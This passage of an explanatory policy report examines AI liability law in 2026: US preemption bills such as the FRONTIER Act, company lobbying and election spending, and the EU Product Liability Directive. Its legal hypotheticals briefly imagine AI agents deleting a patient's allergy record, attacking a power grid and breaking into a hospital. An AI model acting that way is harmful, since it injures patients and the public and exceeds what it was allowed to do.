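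### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to hire federally licensed auditors twice a year. For three years, it would also have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026).

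Ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived the draft, because negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't specifically regulate AI. A state law that made frontier developers strictly liable would have been at greater risk, especially one like the ARCH Act, which covers developing and training models as well as releasing them. The draft could therefore have left existing claims alone while stopping states from strengthening them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

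States had been raising that floor. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed SB 315, told Transformer for its article *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that stronger state laws gave safety advocates a better negotiating position. Developers that already have to pay for audits in Illinois also have less to lose from a federal audit requirement.

Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require transparency and independent assessments from developers that invest heavily in AI research. In the sponsors' announcement, published by Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" as an alternative to different rules in fifty states.

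Uniformity is a reasonable goal for paperwork, but it could undermine tort claims, because juries in different states will disagree about what reasonable care requires. If a court decided that Congress wanted one national safety standard, a developer could argue, as Honda did, that a verdict requiring more than that standard would obstruct Congress's goal.

In November, Trahan planned a federal floor, a minimum that states could exceed. Under that plan, a jury could expect more than the federal minimum without contradicting what Congress wanted. A floor would also fit better with Trahan's CLAIM Act, which is meant to make it easier to sue developers.

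### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should override state law only if it passes federal rules at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals. Even then, Anthropic said, federal law should displace only state rules on specific subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and should not remove tort claims outside those subjects, either openly or by implication. Anthropic also argued that complying with federal rules should not give developers immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under any state law that still applied.

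This would protect victims much better than SB 3444 or the RISE Act. The rule against implied preemption addresses the problem in *Geier*, and the rule against presumptions would let a developer use its compliance only as evidence. Anthropic was arguing against its own financial interest, since it would benefit from immunity.

However, the framework clearly protects tort claims only outside the subjects that Congress takes over. Suppose an agent attacks a power grid, and the victims allege that its developer was careless in testing it for catastrophic risks. Testing is one of those subjects, so the developer could argue that federal law had displaced the claim. The rule against immunity might not help the victims, because it applies only where state law still applies. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, but Congress would need to close the gap explicitly.

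On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

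That rewrite could determine whether victims can sue. A bill that barred state "requirements" on testing without expressly preserving tort claims would let developers rely on *Riegel*, even if Anthropic meant only to replace state reporting rules. If the bill preserved all tort claims, including those about testing for catastrophic risks, and ruled out implied preemption, victims could still sue a developer that had followed every federal rule.

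## What has the European Union decided?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, makes companies strictly liable when defective software, including AI, injures someone. A directive is an EU law that tells each member state what its own laws must achieve. The European Commission also proposed a directive to help people with other kinds of claims against AI companies, but withdrew it in 2025.

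### Who can claim, and for what

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union replaced a 1985 law with the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive defines software as a product however customers get it, including through the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much weaker in the EU.

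Information is not a product, however. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a reader hurt by following a newspaper column could not use the old directive, because bad advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A developer could make only a weak comparison between a chatbot's answer and that column, because the answer comes from software the developer built, and the new directive names AI systems among the products it covers.

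Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, although heirs, insurers and consumer groups can sometimes sue in a victim's place. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work.

| What happens | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| The clinic's patient falls ill after the agent deletes the allergy record | Yes |
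| The clinic pays to restore its records | No, because the clinic is not a person and the data were for work |
| An agent deletes a family's photos | Yes, unless the family can restore them for free |
| A chatbot user develops a recognized mental illness | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| An agent commits its user to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs | No, because the loss is purely financial |

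ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. The clinic's software supplier would therefore count as a manufacturer. If the underlying model was defective, its developer would be liable too, and the patient could collect the full amount from either. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient could also sue its EU importer or authorized representative.

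The directive might cover an agent that a developer is only testing, though American product liability law does not. A company that builds a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but it is liable only once someone has put the product on the EU market or used it commercially there. A developer that ran its tests in California could argue that neither had happened.

### Proving a defect

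Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The victim doesn't have to propose a safer design. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, so a developer can't escape liability by blaming an agent's autonomy.

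The victim must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The developer may have to compile new documents from its records.
- The court presumes a defect if the developer doesn't comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
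- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause such harm.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The developer can try to rebut each presumption. The victim can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the model works, which matters because the developer may not fully understand the model either.

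### Defenses

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. An AI developer can't do this if the defect comes from software or updates it still controls, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Following the law is a defense only if the law required the defect. A court can reduce the award if the victim was careless, but not because someone else contributed to the harm, so a developer still owes full compensation if a hacker exploits a defect. Developers can't use their terms of service to limit what they owe victims.

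The development risk defense protects a manufacturer that proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available. Saying that language models are unpredictable would not be enough. The defense fails if a published testing method would have revealed the defect, even if no competitor used that method. This standard applies for the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control, so the developer of a hosted model has to keep looking for defects after release.

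Under the directive, a developer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have found. This defense weakens the incentive to look for better safety methods, because a developer would lose the defense if research made such defects detectable. Weil gives this as one reason for favoring strict liability. Member states can restrict or drop the defense. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while nine other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, have chosen to keep it.

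### Open-source software

The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes an open-source model as a hobby is exempt. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the student, is liable for the model's defects.

Software given away for free can still count as commercial. It usually does if the supplier gets personal data in exchange, and it can if the supplier is promoting something else. A large developer that publishes a model's weights to attract customers would probably have trouble qualifying for the exemption. The license also has to let anyone use, change and share the software, and some open-weight licenses restrict this. The exemption therefore gives commercial developers much less reason to publish weights just to avoid liability than an exemption for all open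 models would.

### Which countries are ready?

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. At least four of the 27 member states have passed theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on October 27. Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament by late summer. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported no significant progress in 13 countries, including France and Spain. Ireland's government says it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

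The Commission can take late countries to court. It usually starts with a formal letter that gives the government two months to reply. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that it did this over other directives in September. That won't immediately help someone injured in Spain in January, because under the Court of Justice's case law, people can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The victim would have to rely on Spain's existing law or sue the Spanish state for being late.

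Which rules apply also depends on when a product is released. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the new directive to cover products released after December 8, 2026, instead of December 9. The 1985 rules still govern a model released in November 2026, unless its developer later changes it so much that it counts as a new product. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two sets of rules will coexist for about ten years.

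### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for people who sue under national fault rules, which resemble American negligence law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

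On February 11, 2025, the European Commission announced that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". This was largely a prediction, because according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, national governments had held only preliminary discussions and Poland, which was chairing their meetings, wanted to continue.

The technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. In ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, industry figures said the withdrawal could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation". Others questioned whether the proposal was still needed once the EU had adopted the AI Act, its main law regulating AI, and the Product Liability Directive. Parliament's consumer protection committee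 called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

The announcement came after a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance had criticized European AI regulation, so people suspected American pressure. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that such pressure may have influenced the Commission but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", according to the law firm Wiggin. Consumer groups, including the European organization BEUC, asked the Commission to start work on new liability rules. Some lawmakers and governments tried to save the proposal, but the Commission confirmed in July that it would not revive it (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The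 Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October 6.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in each country, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). That may well be true, but withdrawing it was a poor way to make the law more uniform, because without it fault claims depend on 27 national systems that don't share even its minimum rules on evidence.

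### A missed cancer and a refused loan

Suppose a patient in Germany photographs a mole with an AI app released in January 2027. The app rates the mole harmless, but it is a melanoma. A doctor finds the melanoma eight months later, after it has spread, and the patient loses €300,000, mostly in income.

The Product Liability Directive covers this case. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* confirms that it applies to apps designed to diagnose specific diseases. The missed melanoma doesn't prove a defect, because good dermatologists miss some too. But the patient could ask for the developer's test results, which might show, for example, that the app misses 5% of melanomas on light skin and 30% on dark skin. A court could decide that people with dark skin are entitled to expect better. The developer might answer that the cancer would have spread anyway. If late treatment is a typical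 result of this kind of defect, the court would presume that the defect caused the harm, and the developer would have to disprove it.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model that has learned to mark down applicants from immigrant neighborhoods. The bank refuses someone a loan, and they pay €6,000 more in interest elsewhere. The applicant can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough. They have to rely mainly on national law, including the anti-discrimination laws that the EU requires. EU data protection law may also offer compensation. A claim against the model's developer would normally require proof of fault.

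The withdrawn directive would have made that claim easier. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so a court could have ordered the bank or the developer to disclose how the model worked. The applicant would still have had to prove that the developer had carelessly used biased training data, but the court could then have presumed that this led to the refusal. National law would also have had to allow compensation for the €6,000. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the similar example of job applicants whom an AI system discriminates against.

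The AI Act doesn't fill this gap. For many violations, regulators can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but neither the patient nor the loan applicant would receive any of that money. A violation can still help the patient, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the app was defective.

### Comparison with American law

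The patient would find it easier to establish a defect in Europe than in most American states, because the directive counts software as a product and doesn't require the patient to propose a safer design. The relaxed standard of proof is less generous than it sounds, though, because many European courts normally demand a high degree of probability. A court that accepts "likely" may only be applying something close to the ordinary American standard.

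American plaintiffs usually get more evidence than European ones, because before trial they can demand a wide range of documents and question a company's employees under oath. Court-ordered disclosure is new to German product liability law, but Germany's parliament extended it to suppliers and other third parties and rejected an explicit ban on speculative requests. Plaintiffs abroad already use documents from American lawsuits, so they could use evidence from the ChatGPT cases in European courts.

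The directive provides only compensation, and most EU countries don't award punitive damages, so Weil's plan to charge developers for near misses has no obvious place in European law. The directive also forbids member states to cap a manufacturer's liability, so they couldn't adopt a limit like the Price-Anderson Act's for injuries the directive covers. But it doesn't require insurance, so a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, just as in the United States. Germany's parliament has asked the government to consider a privately funded compensation scheme and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

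The cost of suing also affects which victims go to court. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyer, and injury lawyers often work for about a third of whatever they win. In much of Europe the loser pays at least part of the winner's costs, and many countries restrict fees that depend on winning. Suppose the melanoma patient has a 50% chance of winning €300,000, and each side's lawyers cost €30,000. An American lawyer would expect to earn €50,000 and would take the case, so the patient would risk almost nothing. If the loser paid all the costs, a patient who lost would owe €60,000, and many people can't take that risk.

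The European rule can be better for small, strong claims. Suppose a victim has a 90% chance of winning €15,000, and each side's lawyers cost €6,000. An American lawyer would expect to earn only €4,500, so would turn the case down. Under the European rule, the victim would come out €12,300 ahead on average. Victims with similar claims can also share the cost, because every EU country must now allow collective lawsuits on behalf of consumers.

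## What have AI companies lobbied for, and why?

Most of the large AI companies and their investors want Congress to replace at least some state AI laws with national rules, but they disagree about how liable developers should be for harm their models cause. Google wants developers to be exempt from liability when users misuse their models, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants limits on damages, and Anthropic opposes giving developers immunity for following federal rules.

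### What they told the White House in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

OpenAI explicitly asked for protection from liability. In its submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed that developers who volunteered to work with the federal government on security risks would get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule, although Newsom had vetoed it the previous September. He didn't explain what the protections would include besides preemption, or name any test that a model would have to pass. Dean Ball said the plan confused him, and The Verge Today (2025) noted that it contained no national framework to replace the state laws.

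Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. In a separate part on the rules America should promote abroad, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in making or using AI should be liable for that step, and that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

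These two principles conflict when Google runs the model itself. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* gives the example of someone using a future version of Gemini to create a new pathogen. Google could refuse the request or close the account, so under its own control principle it should bear some responsibility. The exemption makes more sense for open-weight models. In 2024, Google told a federal agency that developers give up much of their control once they share a model, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA Fields Recommendations for New AI Liability Framework*.

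*a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) asks the government to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of how companies develop it. It argues that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law forbids using one to hurt people. This leaves out product liability. A company that sells a laptop whose battery catches fire can owe damages, even if no statute specified how to build the battery.

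a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* is much more specific. It recommends that:

- courts presume that the user, not the developer, is liable for what a model produces in response to a prompt
- legislators consider capping damages and setting a deadline for lawsuits, counted from a product's release
- each defendant pay only its own share of the damages
- legislators consider letting government officials, instead of private plaintiffs, bring cases over AI development

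In the clinic's case, the developer could argue that the receptionist prompted the deletion. The patient could try to rebut the presumption, but a16z's example of when a plaintiff should be able to do so is a developer that intentionally designed its product to do wrong. Suppose the patient succeeded, and the jury set damages at $2 million and the developer's share at 20%. If total damages were capped at $1 million, the developer would owe 20% of that, or $200,000. Under joint and several liability without a cap, it could owe the full $2 million. If only officials could sue, the patient would have no claim against the developer.

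The guide cites the vaccine compensation program and the 1994 aircraft law as models for the caps and deadlines. But a16z doesn't propose an equivalent of the vaccine program's no-fault compensation or the aircraft law's exception for people on the ground.

Meta's and Microsoft's positions are less clear. Meta asked in 2024 for federal legislation to avoid a "fragmented regulatory environment", and both companies opposed SB 1047. Microsoft seems to have published nothing as detailed as Google's or a16z's statements on who should pay for harm.

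### What has changed since

OpenAI now accepts mandatory safety rules. In May 2026, Lehane described a strategy he calls "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI, with Congress deadlocked, would persuade Democratic states to pass laws that advance its plan for a national framework (Bordelon, 2026, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*). The next month, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed building federal rules on the state safety laws. A critique by the Institute for Security and Technology found that the blueprint specified preemption "far more fully" than how to measure a model's dangers or who would assess them.

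*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that in September, OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks on a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft under discussion would also have overridden state AI laws. OpenAI has therefore become much more supportive of regulation while continuing to seek preemption of state laws. It disowned the safe harbor in the Illinois bill, but it isn't clear whether it still wants the other "liability protections" it sought in 2025.

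Anthropic has moved toward preempting state law, at least in practice. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption without an equally strong federal law, but the bill it circulated privately in October would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Victims already can't sue under the state frontier safety laws, but the bill would stop them from citing a breach of the overridden state duties as evidence of carelessness. They could cite a breach of the new federal duties instead.

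Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's business interests have won out over its safety concerns. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports a milder view from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

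### The campaign to override state laws

The industry's first major attempt at preemption failed in 2025. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Like Obernolte and Trahan's later draft, the moratorium would probably have allowed ordinary negligence claims but blocked new strict liability laws for AI.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI had already undermined this approach by acknowledging, in a footnote to its March submission, that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state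 statute, but an executive order can't by itself repeal the duty of care that state courts apply to everyone.

By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The White House had by then sent Congress its March framework, which would shield developers from penalties for their users' crimes. The framework also warned against "open-ended liability" in rules to protect children. Tree of Woe's *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* praises this warning as a check on vague mandates.

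Trade groups also fight individual state bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as one of a series of setbacks. The latest involves the FRONTIER Act, which originally would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's November revision would let stronger state laws stand.

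### How much they have spent

OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to the campaign group Issue One (cited in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on but don't have to say how much they spent on each. Alphabet and Meta also lobby on subjects such as antitrust and privacy, so the filings don't show how much of the money went toward AI liability.

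Campaign spending is easier to trace, but no easier to tie to liability in particular. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. The network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The network's other entities may account for some of the difference.

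The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
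| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary for a seat in Congress in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on primaries overall. Neither version of the RAISE Act would have let victims sue, so even this fight was mostly about regulation rather than liability. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* identifies preemption as a key dispute between the groups.

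Public records don't always show where the money went. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz personally gave $116 million during the election cycle, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republicans. These totals don't show how much was spent on AI policy, let alone on liability. The Brockmans also gave as individuals, so their donations don't establish OpenAI's position.

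### Would state laws conflict?

Companies often support this argument by counting bills. a16z (2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the first months of 2026. But most bills fail. CCIA counted 1,134 in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them, about 12%. Many state AI bills concern subjects such as deepfakes or hiring bias, which have little to do with whether a developer pays for an injury.

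Different state laws also don't necessarily conflict. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Tort law has always varied by state, yet carmakers sell the same cars in every state.

A better argument from companies is that one state's law can determine whether a model is available in other states. A developer normally releases one model for the whole country, so if California makes it too risky to release, people in Texas lose it too, although they had no vote on California's law. A model that a lenient state allows can also injure people in a strict one. Both problems are good reasons for a national rule, but not for removing state claims before Congress has agreed on anything to replace them.

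In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Federal taxes are roughly 17% of GDP, so the revenue estimate implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output, or a little under 1% of GDP over ten years.

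That is possible if AI is very productive and state laws would slow its adoption considerably, but the estimate rests on CCIA's assumptions about both. The saving would be about $320 billion if preemption had half the assumed effect on tax revenue, and $39 billion if it had none. The estimate covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it doesn't show what limiting liability would save. Liability might speed up adoption, because a hospital may be more willing to buy an AI system if the developer has to pay for the system's mistakes. The estimate also counts only savings to the Treasury, not the harm that the state laws would have prevented.

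### Would liability help China?

Lehane argued that state laws could weaken America's position because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He is clearly right about enforcement in the case of Chinese developers with no assets in the United States.

But damages don't delay a release the way a required test or license does. They raise its expected cost, and how much that slows American developers depends on how much harm their models do. Developers can pay for harm that is small compared with their revenue and keep going. If the harm is large, the public has a reason to want them to slow down, even if China doesn't.

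This argument is strongest for open-weight models. Suppose an American developer stops publishing its models because strangers might misuse them, and its users switch to a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The misuse continues, and the victims have nobody they can realistically sue. This supports a narrower rule for open models, such as liability only for careless releases, but it doesn't justify protecting a company that runs its model on its own servers.

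### Would lawsuits crush small companies?

a16z warns of a "liability cartel", in which only large companies can afford to be sued. Suppose a weak lawsuit would cost $2 million to defend through trial. A startup with $5 million in the bank might pay $1 million to settle it, even if it would probably win. Google could easily afford to fight.

This is a real problem, but a16z's remedies aren't limited to small companies. The presumption that users are liable would protect Google as much as a startup, and a cap on damages would most benefit whoever caused the most harm. Faster dismissal of weak cases, which a16z also recommends, would help startups more directly, and making the loser pay in frivolous cases could also help.

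Legislators can also exempt small companies. The main duties in California's SB 53, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption, so a16z's objection applies better to that bill. Exempting small companies from tort law altogether would go too far, because a startup's agent can delete a patient's allergy record just as easily as OpenAI's can. Small companies are also more likely to be unable to pay the damages a court awards.

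### Are juries too unpredictable, and is existing law enough?

a16z fears that juries will impose massive damages on developers for what their users did. The experience of implant suppliers shows that unpredictable lawsuits can drive companies out of a market. But no jury seems to have decided a ChatGPT case yet, so it is too early to say that juries treat AI developers unfairly.

Damages caps would make awards more predictable, but the largest awards would be too small. This contradicts a16z's principle that a company's costs should be "commensurate with the harm caused". Clearer legal duties would reduce uncertainty without undercompensating the people with the worst injuries. a16z also supports clearer duties, provided they cover only harm the developer could reasonably have anticipated and meaningfully contributed to.

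a16z also argues that existing law already covers harm from AI, because using AI is no defense to fraud or negligence. But when it discusses the lawsuits that rely on existing law, it warns that victories for the plaintiffs could "dramatically suppress AI development", and it asks for new presumptions, caps and procedures. Existing law can't be both good enough to make new duties unnecessary and so dangerous that developers need protection from it. a16z could reply that the law is sound when plaintiffs sue the right person, namely the user. But a user who commits a crime often can't pay, and when an agent breaks into a hospital during a developer's own test, there is no outside user to sue.

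### Whose interests do these positions serve?

AI companies and their investors save money if victims can't sue. The venture capital firm a16z argues that it has mixed interests, because its funds last 10 to 20 years and a public backlash against unsafe AI would hurt its investments. That gives it a reason to want AI to be reasonably safe, but it could still prefer that someone else pay for accidents.

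Lawyers for injured people have the opposite interest, because they earn more if Congress creates new rights to sue. Large developers may also gain from rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics often suspect Anthropic of seeking such rules, but its framework covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. It could burden a rival that had just crossed either threshold, but not a typical startup.

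Josh Hawley is suspicious of the companies' calls for regulation. At his September hearing, he accused AI executives of warning about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility for the damage their products do. MeriTalk reported that he also objected to proposals that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law and let them help write their own rules. An antitrust exemption could help developers agree on safety measures, but it could also help them agree to keep those measures minimal.

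The financial interests on each side don't show who is right. DuPont had an obvious interest in complaining about lawsuits over jaw implants, but the fall in implant patents suggests that its complaint was justified. A plaintiff's lawyer who wants a third of the damages may still have a client whom a careless company injured. Knowing people's motives is more useful for spotting what they leave out, such as the injuries missing from CCIA's estimate.

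### After the November 2026 elections

Leading the Future's success rate of 41 out of 48 is inflated by the many candidates it backed in safe seats. It lost several of its riskier races, including a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combined the spending of crypto and AI groups and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto's main super PAC spent far more than either AI network, so this is only a rough measure of how well the AI groups' spending worked.

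Leading the Future helped keep Bores out of Congress. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on AI regulation in Colorado, both won seats with Public First's help. Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Democrats have promised investigations of technology companies, but they have not prioritized a general right to sue developers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals in Congress as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Lawmakers haven't agreed on federal preemption of state laws.

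Some narrower plans include liability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for AI liability rules, incident reporting and a government power to halt dangerous models.

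Trahan may also move ahead with the FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by early December. If the revised bill passed, companies would have to follow a federal safety law and still face stricter state ones, the outcome CCIA and a16z have spent two years trying to prevent.
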